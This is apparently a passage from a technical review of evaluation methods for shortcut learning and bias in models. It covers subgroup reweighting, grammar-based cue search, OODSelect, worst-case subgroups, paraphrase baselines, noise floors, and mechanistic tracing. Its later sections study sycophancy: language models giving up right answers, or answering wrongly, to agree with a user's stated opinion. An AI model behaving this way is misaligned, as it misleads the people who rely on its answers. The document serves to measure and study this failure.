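All of this assumes that the named subgroups are the right ones. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case in which they were not. A model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays was more accurate for one sex than the other, and rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women. Once the test data were balanced for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

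Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in three image datasets and one text dataset, CivilComments, where the shortcut was mention of gender. The comments formed two subgroups, those that mention religion and those that do not. In the training data, mention of gender matched the toxicity label for 95% of comments in one subgroup and 80% in the other. A model that used only this shortcut would be 15 points more accurate on the first subgroup, even though it ignored religion. The trained model showed a gap of 9.5 points on data with the same correlations. On a balanced test set, the gap fell to 0.6 points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 88.6% to 72.6%.

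A developer who saw the first gap would probably try to correct for religion. The researchers tested this with four methods, including group DRO and resampling, on each of the four datasets. Correcting with the subgroups that showed the gap made the model worse than no correction in 10 of the 16 experiments. The harm was small for group DRO and resampling, where accuracy on the worse of the two subgroups averaged 69.4%, compared with 70.5% without correction, a difference within the variation between runs. Some of the other methods did much more harm. Grouping the data by the real shortcut and the label instead raised average accuracy on the worse subgroup to 77.9%.

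Reweighting changes how much each subgroup counts but not the mix of items inside it. If the shortcut matches the label for 95% of the items in one religion subgroup and 80% in the other, no choice of weights can bring the overall match rate below 80%. Splitting each subgroup further by label doesn't help. Reweighting can remove the link between shortcut and label only if the subgroups separate items on which the shortcut is right from items on which it is wrong.

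An incomplete list of subgroups causes a related problem. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one subgroup that group DRO can't omit without risking harm or losing its advantage over ordinary training. If it is omitted, either ordinary training solves the remaining problem equally well, or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted subgroup than ordinary training would. The theorem doesn't establish how often harm occurs, and a partial list helped in their test on CivilComments. When they gave group DRO only one identity, such as Muslim or Black, the worst accuracy over all identities was between 63% and 67%, compared with 48% for ordinary training. The model may have been making similar mistakes about several identities, so that correcting them for one also corrected them for others.

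### Finding candidate shortcuts with a grammar

When nobody has a good list of cues, a program can search the training data for them. Earlier programs counted single words or short phrases. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) looked for more abstract patterns, such as "the second sentence repeats the first but adds an adjective".

They first fitted a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences with a probability for each rule, to the training texts without their labels. For tasks with two sentences, a single tree describes both. Its leaves are pairs of words, such as man/woman where one word replaces another, or a blank paired with "tall" where the second sentence adds a word. The program then took every branch of every tree as a possible cue and measured how much its presence reveals about the label. With Z = 1 if the branch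 is present and 0 if not, this mutual information is

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) × log[p(y, z) ÷ (p(y) p(z))],

summed over all labels y and both values of z. It is zero if the branch and the label are independent.

In IMDb film reviews, the search found numerical ratings such as "4 / 10" and found that negative reviews mention the film's length almost three times as often as positive ones. In SNLI, sentence pairs in which the verb was replaced with an opposite, such as "standing" with "sitting", were labeled contradiction 93% of the time. In a set of question pairs from Quora, two questions about certain popular topics, such as New Year's resolutions or the 2016 US election, were usually paraphrases of each other.

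A cue can have high mutual information with the label without being a shortcut, because the content that determines the answer also correlates with the label. For example, a sentence saying that a man is standing often does contradict one saying that he is sitting. Friedman and colleagues let the user of the method decide which patterns are undesirable.

To see whether trained models used these patterns, they split the validation items containing each pattern into those where it points to the right answer and those where it points to a wrong one. These are BERT's results for some of the patterns.

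| Pattern | Dataset | Usual answer | Pattern right | Pattern wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verb | SNLI | contradiction | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Opposite subject (man/woman) | SNLI | contradiction | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Added adjective | SNLI | neutral | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Popular discussion topic | Quora | paraphrase | 98.4% | 56.9% |
| Deleted word | Quora | not a paraphrase | 85.4% | 86.8% |

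Friedman and colleagues report that accuracy was lower for every pattern when the pattern pointed to the wrong answer, but deleted words are an exception, so BERT apparently did not rely on every cue in its training data. Some of the large drops were measured on few items. If the validation data had the same mix as the training data, only about 13 validation pairs contained opposite verbs without being contradictions. Such pairs are also unusual and may be hard for any reader.

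### Searching for items on which better models do worse

A grammar can find only patterns that its rules can express. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, which needs no description of the cue. It searches the results of many models for signs of the cue.

Models that do better on the ordinary test usually also do better on data from a new source, such as another hospital, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. Some researchers took this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that gained ordinary accuracy from a shortcut should lose accuracy where the shortcut fails. Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that the pattern holds on average but reverses within large groups of items.

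They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the original source and recorded which items from the new source each model got right. An optimisation program then searched for a subset of S new items that minimises

correlation(ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the subset) + λ × (S − number of items chosen)².

The correlation is computed across models, and the second term, with strength λ, keeps the subset near the required size. Items can be partly in the subset, which makes the search manageable. The final correlation is computed on models not used in the search. The table shows, for each dataset, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3.

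| Dataset | Type | New items | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | images | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | text | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | images | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from four photo collections | images | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | images | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | images | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
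| Objects in four artistic styles | images | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only one of the seven tests uses text, and it contains about an eighth of all the items. The models in that test ranged from BERT to GPT-2, all far older than current assistants.

In the MIT news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range comes from the paper's rounded figures for these shares. But a correlation of −0.3 is weak. Ordinary accuracy then accounts for about 9% of the variation between models on the subset, so their ranking is far from completely reversed. The X-ray result is stronger, with a correlation of −0.60 on the subset and 0.86 on the full set.

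The size of a subset can also overstate the number of items on which better models do worse. Suppose 1,000 comments give a correlation of −0.5, and the program adds 1,000 comments that every model classifies correctly. The differences in accuracy between models on the subset halve, but the correlation stays at −0.5 (apart from a small effect of the paper's accuracy scale). A large subset can therefore include neutral items like these, and readers cannot tell from the shares how many there are.

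Salaudeen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the reversal. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, so dividing the data does not by itself reverse it. The items that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not produce the negative correlation. On the X-rays, the reversal was weaker but remained when the models used for the search and for the final check had different architectures.

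Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a harmless comment is labelled "toxic", better models will more often call it harmless and be marked wrong, which gives a negative correlation without any shortcut. This explanation is less likely for the image datasets, because vision-language models not trained on the task showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00, and wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the better ones too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this result as proof that such models avoid shortcuts, since the models may have seen the datasets before. No comparable check exists for the comments.

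### The worst subgroup above a minimum size

Another approach is to ask how badly a model could do on any sufficiently large part of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the tester choose some attributes Z, such as the length of the prompt, and a minimum share α, such as 20%. Let μ(Z) be the model's average loss on items with attributes Z. The worst-case loss is the highest average of μ(Z) over all subgroups that are defined by Z and make up at least a share α of the data. There may be infinitely many such subgroups, but the answer has a simple form:

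W(α) = the minimum over η of { η + (1 ÷ α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) }.

The best η is the value of μ(Z) that only a share α of the items exceed. W(α) is therefore the average of μ(Z) over the worst α of the data, so we can calculate it without examining each subgroup.

Model B from the earlier example, which follows the user on 30% of sums, has an error rate of 7% on the 90% of items where the user is right and 37% on the 10% where the user is wrong. If Z records whether the user is right, W(10%) is 37%. For α = 20%, half of the worst-case subgroup has to come from the easier items, so W(20%) is (37 + 7) ÷ 2 = 22%. When the minimum share α is larger than the affected subgroup's share, W(α) understates the error rate on that subgroup.

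Testers who cannot settle on a minimum share α can instead choose the highest acceptable loss and calculate the smallest α that satisfies it. If the limit for Model B is a 20% error rate, the smallest α is 23%, so every subgroup defined by Z that contains at least 23% of the items meets the limit.

Searching over all subgroups removes the need to choose subgroups, but the result still depends on which attributes Z records. Suppose Z records only whether the user said "correct" or "incorrect", and users are right 90% of the time in both cases. Model B's error rate is then 10% for each statement, so W(α) is 10% for every α and doesn't show that the model relies on users. If Z instead identified every item, the worst 10% of the data for any model with 90% accuracy would be the items it got wrong, and its worst-case error rate would be 100%.

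μ(Z) is unknown because testers see only the loss on individual items. Li and colleagues estimate it by training a second model on one part of the data to predict the loss from Z. In another part, they select the share α with the highest predicted loss and use the observed losses there to correct the estimate. They then swap the parts and average the results. Like choosing the worst subgroup on one half of the items and measuring it on the other, this avoids the bias of an observed minimum. However, if the second model predicts poorly, it will select the wrong items and make the tested model look safer than it is. The experiments cover drug dosing and satellite images, so they don't test whether the method helps find shortcuts in language models.

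### Checking a found subgroup on new items

A subgroup named in advance tests a stated hypothesis. If a model does equally well on items with and without negation words, testers have some evidence that it does not rely on those words, but they learn nothing about whether it relies on opposite verbs or popular topics. Searching the data for subgroups can reveal failures that nobody suspected, but among thousands of possible subgroups, some will score badly by chance and others because their items are hard.

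Testing a subgroup on new items can rule out chance as the cause of its low accuracy. Friedman and colleagues found their patterns in the training data and measured accuracy on validation data, so they did not choose the patterns for their low scores. OODSelect's final check uses new models but the same items, so it shows that the failure is common to many models but not that it would recur on new data. The program also picks individual items, so it gives no rule for deciding whether a new comment belongs to the subset.

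Such a rule requires a description of what the items have in common, which has been difficult to produce. One category of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common in the selected X-rays than in the full set (68% compared with 61%), but the difference is too small to define the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe the selected images, but the descriptions were unreliable. The researchers name no shortcut for the comments, so their text result is evidence of a hidden failure with an unknown cause.

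Even a failure that recurs on new items may occur because the items are difficult, or because they share a property that is correlated with the real shortcut, as sex was with chest drains. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested three of their patterns by editing examples. In one SNLI example, the premise is that two black dogs are splashing around on a beach. The researchers changed the hypothesis from "The dogs are playing with a ball" to "The dogs are playing with a white ball". The colour of the ball does not conflict with the colour of the dogs, so the right answer is "neutral", but the pair now contains the opposites "black" and "white".

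They made 281 sets of such edits and counted only those whose original version BERT had classified correctly. In 71% of these, BERT answered "contradiction" to at least one edited version. BERT's success on the originals and the direction of its errors both favour the shortcut explanation over difficulty. The percentage is somewhat inflated, because a set counts even if it contains only one error. It also includes any cases in which adding an unrelated adjective, such as "large", would have changed BERT's answer too.

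## Edits that should change nothing, as a baseline for the gap

Language models change some of their answers after almost any edit, not just after added adjectives. This is the main difficulty in inferring from a changed answer that a model relies on a shortcut. To account for it, testers can also make a baseline edit to the same items, one that preserves meaning, such as a paraphrase. Only a flip rate above the baseline is evidence that the shortcut matters.

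### Changing the patient's gender, or just the wording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models 919 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, in *Compared to What?*. Each question describes a patient and asks about the diagnosis, and the researchers excluded questions where gender is clinically relevant. They swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and counted how often the models' answers changed. Separately, they kept the patient's gender and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence.

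| Model | Flip rate, gender swapped | Flip rate, paraphrased | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |

The smaller model's 14.9% is weak evidence of gender bias, because the paraphrases suggest that it would have changed nearly as many answers after any edit of that size. It may still respond to gender, since the p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a true excess of three points over the paraphrase rate would fit the data. The larger model changed its answers half as often but did show a small excess.

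The difficulty is that nobody can change a patient's gender in a text without changing words. The new words may be rarer, or may fit the rest of the sentence differently, and the model can respond to that as well. Researchers in causal inference call such an edit a compound treatment, because it bundles the intended change with incidental ones. In the log-odds model, changing the opinion from s to s′ moved the prediction by λ(s) − λ(s′) and nothing else. For a model that is sensitive to wording, a second term remains:

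change in log-odds = effect of the shortcut + effect of the incidental wording.

The second term can have either sign and varies from item to item. No single edit can separate the two.

### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it changes about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) they paraphrased in medical cases from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore exaggerate the edit's effect, and the reverse would understate it.

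They therefore measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed a share within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.2 received the measured share as feedback and had up to 50 attempts. In one case, swapping the gender changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". If no attempt came close enough, they generally kept the closest one below the target so that the baseline would not change too much of the text.

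To test a difference in flip rates, they resampled the items with replacement 1,000 times (10,000 for MedQA), using the same items for both edits each time. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the targeted edit caused no more flips than the paraphrase.

They then applied this method to MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical cases whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language such as "maybe", and added colourful language such as exclamations. With three yes/no questions, two Llama models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. After a correction for multiple testing, only five were significant, all for colourful language and the smaller model. On whether the patient could manage at home, colourful language flipped the answer 17 percentage points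 more often than the matched paraphrase did.

The null results for gender are weaker evidence than "5 of 120" suggests. The tests overlap heavily because five measures describe the same answers. With 100 cases and flip rates of 5–10%, an edit needs an excess of roughly nine or ten points to pass the corrected threshold, so a gender effect of three or four points would usually go undetected.

Whether uncertain language appears to cause extra flips depends on the baseline. On the same question, rewriting the text in uncertain language caused 12 points more flips in the smaller model than adding a fixed irrelevant sentence at the start, but no more than a matched paraphrase. Adding the sentence changes much less text, so part of the 12-point difference comes from the size of the edit. But the typical uncertain rewrite changed over half of the tokens, and a paraphrase that heavy may itself alter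 the meaning of a medical case. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their tests too strict.

Asking the unchanged question again is an easier baseline, but it only measures chance variation in the model's answers. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeated sampling. Twelve of those 14 did not differ significantly from the paraphrases on any measure.

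The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline.

### Small shifts in a consistent direction

A flip rate counts only changes that cross the decision boundary. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same and the flip rate misses the change. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For answer probabilities P before the edit and Q after it, with M their average,

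JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For the fall from 95% to 85% it is about 0.02. Because every item contributes a value, a paired test can compare the targeted edit with the paraphrase item by item.

The divergence still doesn't measure direction. When testers have reason to expect a particular direction, they can give each edit a sign. Yang and colleagues did this with short biographies of professors and nurses, where they expected models to associate men with professors. They coded a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, then estimated how much the log-odds of "professor" changed with this code.

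For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender in 4,472 biographies flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The signed estimate of the shift in log-odds was about −0.5, so making the person female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. That would lower a probability of 50% to 38%, but most biographies were far from 50%. The models' log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so the shift rarely changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.09), while the divergence and the signed estimate both still showed a clear effect.

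Averaging the signed changes helps reveal a consistent shift because incidental wording raises the log-odds of some items and lowers those of others, so its effects largely cancel. Suppose an edit changes each item's log-odds by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, plus a consistent shift of −0.5. Over 4,472 items, the average signed change has a standard error of about 0.07, so the shift is easy to detect. But the shift increases the average absolute change by only about half a percent.

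The gender bias in these biographies is therefore real but small, and a tester who looked only at flips could easily miss it. The probability measures cannot be calculated for many closed models, because the companies behind those models do not release token probabilities.

### Meaningless text before a question

A model's average accuracy can also hide its sensitivity to irrelevant text. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested eight models, mostly with reasoning turned off, by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions. Each word was a random string of three to eight letters. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

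For each question i, they sampled 20 answers without the text and two with each of ten different texts. Let Δᵢ be the accuracy with the text minus the accuracy without it. Their two measures are

Instability = the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions,

Worst-tail Degradation = −(the average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the largest falls).

Instability counts gains and losses equally, while Worst-tail Degradation is the average drop on the tenth of questions with the largest drops. The table gives some results in percentage points.

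| Model | Benchmark | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | SimpleQA | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |

GPT-5.4's average on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.1 points. Gains and losses together came to 4.6 points, so losses took about 3.4 points off the average and gains added about 1.3. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for 2.6 of the 3.4 points lost.

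On MMLU-Pro, one model's changes were uncorrelated with another's (0.00 on average), so difficult or ambiguous questions do not explain the pattern. A model was somewhat more likely to change on questions where its answers already varied, but this did not predict whether it would improve or get worse. Even ten tokens of made-up words had an effect. For GPT-5.4, the questions that ten tokens affected were almost unrelated to those that 10,000 tokens affected (a correlation of 0.08), which is another reason to match the length of a baseline edit.

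Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Reasoning also reduces the problem. Even the low setting sharply lowered both measures for GPT-5.4, although some questions still got much worse at the high setting.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time with or without the text. Its accuracy on two samples of 20 answers will then differ by about 12.5 points on average, by chance. Choosing the worst tenth of the questions adds the same bias as choosing the lowest of several subgroup scores.

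To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which the text has no effect. For each question, they resampled the 20 answers given without the text into eleven groups, then treated one group as the baseline and the other ten as answers given with the ten texts. They calculated both measures, repeated the process many times, and subtracted the averages from the observed values. The figures in the table include this correction.

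The correction is only approximate. If the text really lowers accuracy from 90% to 40%, chance makes some observed falls larger than 50 points and others smaller, but their average size remains about 50. Subtracting the whole noise floor then removes part of a real effect. A sign of this is that gpt-oss-120b has an average change of −2.1 points but a corrected instability of only 1.2. The true values couldn't differ in this way, because the average size of the changes must be at least the size of the average change. Zhang and colleagues call their method a noise-floor correction, not an unbiased estimate. For Worst-tail Degradation, they also ran a check that selected the worst questions using one set of answers and measured the fall using another.

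Noise of this kind affects the scores for shortcut learning differently. Random gains and losses mostly cancel in an average, so they add little to a contrast gap, but each changed answer counts towards a flip rate. A contrast gap can still include a general cost of rewording, for instance if the model saw the original questions in training. Testers can measure that cost by paraphrasing the originals without changing their right answers:

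contrast gap = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on paraphrases) + (accuracy on paraphrases − accuracy on contrast set).

Only the second part can be due to the shortcut, and some of it may come from harder content instead. A similar subtraction works for added text that doesn't change the right answer. In Yuan and colleagues' Shortcut Suite results, GPT-4 lost 13 more points when the added text contained a negation than when it didn't. If the two additions are otherwise comparable, only those 13 points are due to the negation.

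### Repeated answers and small variations

Models are somewhat inconsistent even on easy questions. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of easy prompts, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a family of prompts had to be right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. Repeating a prompt reveals the intermittent failures, but a test can find a consistent failure on one variant only if it includes that variant.

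Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts. Unlike the changes after meaningless text, these failures often occurred on the same prompt in different models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 for the other three prompts together. Reviewers had checked that all four prompts used the same logic and had clear answers. A small edit can therefore make a question much harder for models in a way that careful reviewers do not notice. If nearly all models fail one rewritten item in a contrast set, testers should check whether the edit made it harder in this way before blaming a shortcut.

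Shared failures can also come from a shared shortcut. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail.

The 86% is probably lower than it would be for ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of their test models had failed. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the result is weaker evidence about text.

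### A neutral sentence in place of an opinion

When the edit adds a user's opinion, the natural baseline is to add an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same place. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) came close to this design in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They gave 56 open models a choice between a true answer and a plausible false one, and kept only the items on which the model preferred the true answer. They then added one of 13 statements. Eight endorsed the false answer, and five gave social information without endorsing any answer.

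| Added statement | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert supports the false answer | 55% |
| The user is very sure of the false answer | 47% |
| A random person supports the false answer | 46% |
| The user offers a reward for the false answer | 33% |
| A majority supports the false answer | 21% |
| The user is very unsure but leans towards the false answer | 17% |
| The user says they are a child, undergraduate, PhD or professor | under 1% |
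| The user offers a reward without naming an answer | under 1% |

The statements in the last two rows caused almost no flips, so a general sensitivity to added text cannot explain the flips in the upper rows. The baseline is much lower than the 14% on MedQA partly because De Marez and colleagues used the models' probabilities, averaged over both orders of the options, so sampling and position added no noise. The models also knew most of the facts well.

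However, the neutral statements never mention the false answer, so part of the effect may come from merely mentioning it, as in Arvin's test with students. A stricter baseline would use statements that mention the false answer without supporting it, such as "it is the shorter of the two answers."

Huang and Zhang reviewed 14 earlier tests of sycophancy and found that none replayed the same conversation with the objection deleted. Seven had a partial control, such as asking the question without an opinion, and seven had none. In one of the partial controls, Kumaran and colleagues kept the adviser's message but made its content neutral. Deleting the objection, as Huang and Zhang do, accounts for chance and for the effect of asking again, but not for the effect of adding a sentence. Shapira and colleagues also use the bare question as their neutral version, although their comparisons between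 sources are more closely matched.

The rest of the message must also match. SycEval's objections end with an instruction to answer concisely, so that a program can grade the reply. Gupta and colleagues tested how much the position of such an instruction matters. On 36 questions that two small models had both answered correctly, moving it from the objection to the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in by 19 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points. The two instructions also differed slightly in wording, so position may not explain the whole effect. Either way, formatting unrelated to the user's opinion changed the models' measured sycophancy.

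Some flips happen because an objection makes the model check its work. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Most of the replies with calculations reached the right verdict. By contrast, when a fairly confident user disagreed, Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict in 98% of the replies that contained no calculation, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A neutral request to check the answer again would be a useful baseline, since it can prompt the same checking without expressing an opinion.

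The length allowed for the reply may matter for the same reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) concludes that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, giving in and correcting itself behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When it has enough space to finish, the two become distinct and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

### Whether answers move towards the opinion

If an opinion only disturbs the model, its new answers should be spread over the other options. If the model defers to the user, they should be concentrated on the option the user named. Consider a question with four options that the model at first answers correctly. Random changes would be split among three wrong options, so the number of switches due to the opinion is roughly

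switches to the named option − ½ × switches to the other two wrong options.

By this formula, almost all of GPT-4's 701 switches from a right answer to a wrong one in PARROT were due to the expert's claim, but only five or six of GPT-5's ten were. The formula assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. A tester can avoid this assumption by adding a second version of the question in which the user names a different wrong option. Arvin did the same kind of check by counting switches to mentioned and unmentioned options separately, and also found that the probabilities moved towards the mentioned options.

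When a question has only two options, every changed answer lands on the other option, so counting where the changes land does not help measure noise. Testers then need to try both correct and incorrect user opinions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares answers to the bare question with answers given after each kind of opinion, and reports four flip rates instead of one. A model that changes from right to wrong after a correct opinion, or from wrong to right after an incorrect one, has moved away from the user's opinion. These flips give a rough estimate of the noise, which is probably too low because an influential opinion also prevents some changes away from it.

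*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) shows why such a check matters. Kim and Flanigan told nine models that experts or a majority favoured one of two answers. On factual questions, models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the message supported the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when it supported the wrong one. On moral questions, both rates were about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell helpful pressure from harmful pressure on moral questions.

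Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral labels only 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. If the labels are unrelated to the models' own views, answers should change towards the labels about as often as away from them, however the models respond to pressure. A model that changed 37% of its answers after any added sentence would give the same result. Adding a message that supports the model's existing answer would test for this, because deference could not explain any flips that followed.

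A model that moves towards the user's opinion may also be returning to its own view. Huang and Zhang inserted into the conversation a verdict that the model had chosen in only a minority of its earlier answers, then had the user disagree with it. Nine of ten models abandoned the verdict more often than they did without the objection, by 32.5 to 76.8 points. What the objection said made little difference, so Huang and Zhang attribute most of the increase to the models returning to their usual verdict.

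The answer format can also make a model's judgement falsely appear to shift in one direction. Huang and Zhang asked both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?", so a consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one. Under pressure, models often shifted towards "no" on both questions, by up to 26 points for Sonnet 4.6. A test using only the first question would count some of these "no" answers as deference to a user who thought the action acceptable. Averaging over both wordings removes most of this bias, unless a model already gives the same answer to one of them every time.

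## Evidence from inside the models

When a model wrongly agrees with a user, it may not have known the answer and taken the user's suggestion as its best guess, or it may have known the answer and followed the user anyway. Both cases produce the same score, even when answers move towards the user's opinion more often than a baseline edit can explain, but only the second means that the opinion hid an ability the model has.

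Testers usually separate the two by first asking the question without any pressure. On the multilingual version of MMLU used by Pokharel and Agrawal, Llama 3.1 8B changed 74% of its answers under pressure and Qwen 2.5 7B changed 52%. Of the answers they changed, 43% of Llama's and 54% of Qwen's had been right at first. But a right first answer does not prove that the model knew it, because the model may have guessed. Llama got about half of these four-option questions right without pressure, so if it either knew an answer or guessed at random, about a third of its right answers were guesses.

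*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tests knowledge separately by having two models choose between a true statement and a false assumption that a user had made in conversation. The models chose the true statement more than 95% of the time, even for conversations in which they had gone along with the assumption on the first turn. Ignorance therefore explains few of those failures, although picking the truth from two statements is easier than noticing a false assumption in passing. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) supports ignorance as an explanation for harder material, concluding that models rarely give way on claims they can easily check and follow the user more often when checking takes more work.

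### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the user's claim is false.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models without chat training. One dataset pairs conversations in which the assistant always agrees with the user and only the truth of the claim varies. On a related set of plain statements, probe error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). Error also fell with model size on the paired conversations. Larger models therefore distinguish true from false claims more clearly.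 But the researchers wrote the assistant's agreement themselves, so these probes detect false claims, not decisions to defer to the user.

Probes also cannot show that the model uses the information they detect. Causal mediation analysis tests this by changing one component's output and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers run the model without the user's opinion and then with it, copy a component's output from the first run into the second, and see whether the original answer returns. They can also remove the component's output.

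### How a stated opinion redirects the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, applied this method to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They started with 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering and kept those that a model answered correctly, both on their own and with the options' letters or texts swapped, but got wrong when the user stated a wrong answer.

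For each change to the model, they calculated

share of the effect undone = (L_patched − L_opinion) ÷ (L_plain − L_opinion),

where L is the log-odds of the right answer against the user's answer. The share is 0 if copying a component has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion, so the model should choose a different letter for a legitimate reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying activity at the last token affected this control only from layer 17 onwards, where the model retrieves its answer. When the user had stated an opinion, copying had an effect from about layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last token before the model retrieves an answer.

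A few early heads accounted for most of this effect. The next table shows how often each model still gave the user's wrong answer after the researchers restored the output of its strongest early heads. The rate was 100% before the change because of how they selected the questions. The last two columns show the largest effects of removing any single head, in percentage points.

| Model | Heads restored | Still gives the user's answer | Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion | Largest loss without it |
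|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Removing several heads together eliminated most of the sycophantic answers in Llama and left its accuracy largely intact on prompts without an opinion. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

The later heads that retrieve the answer carried the right answer when the user gave no opinion, and the user's answer when the user gave one. This qualifies the second reading of a wrong agreement. The model could answer the question, but the opinion changed which answer it retrieved. It does not seem to have retrieved the right answer and then discarded it.

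The same early heads were important when the questions had no answer options, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. In each case, eight of Llama's top ten heads were the same as before. The description test makes it unlikely that these heads simply copy a word from the prompt.

When the user only expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the other heads carried the model's original answer, which suggests that they suppress it, although the evidence for this comes mainly from probes. A benchmark that uses only one kind of pressure may therefore miss a failure with a different mechanism. Gemma changed its answer too rarely for this analysis.

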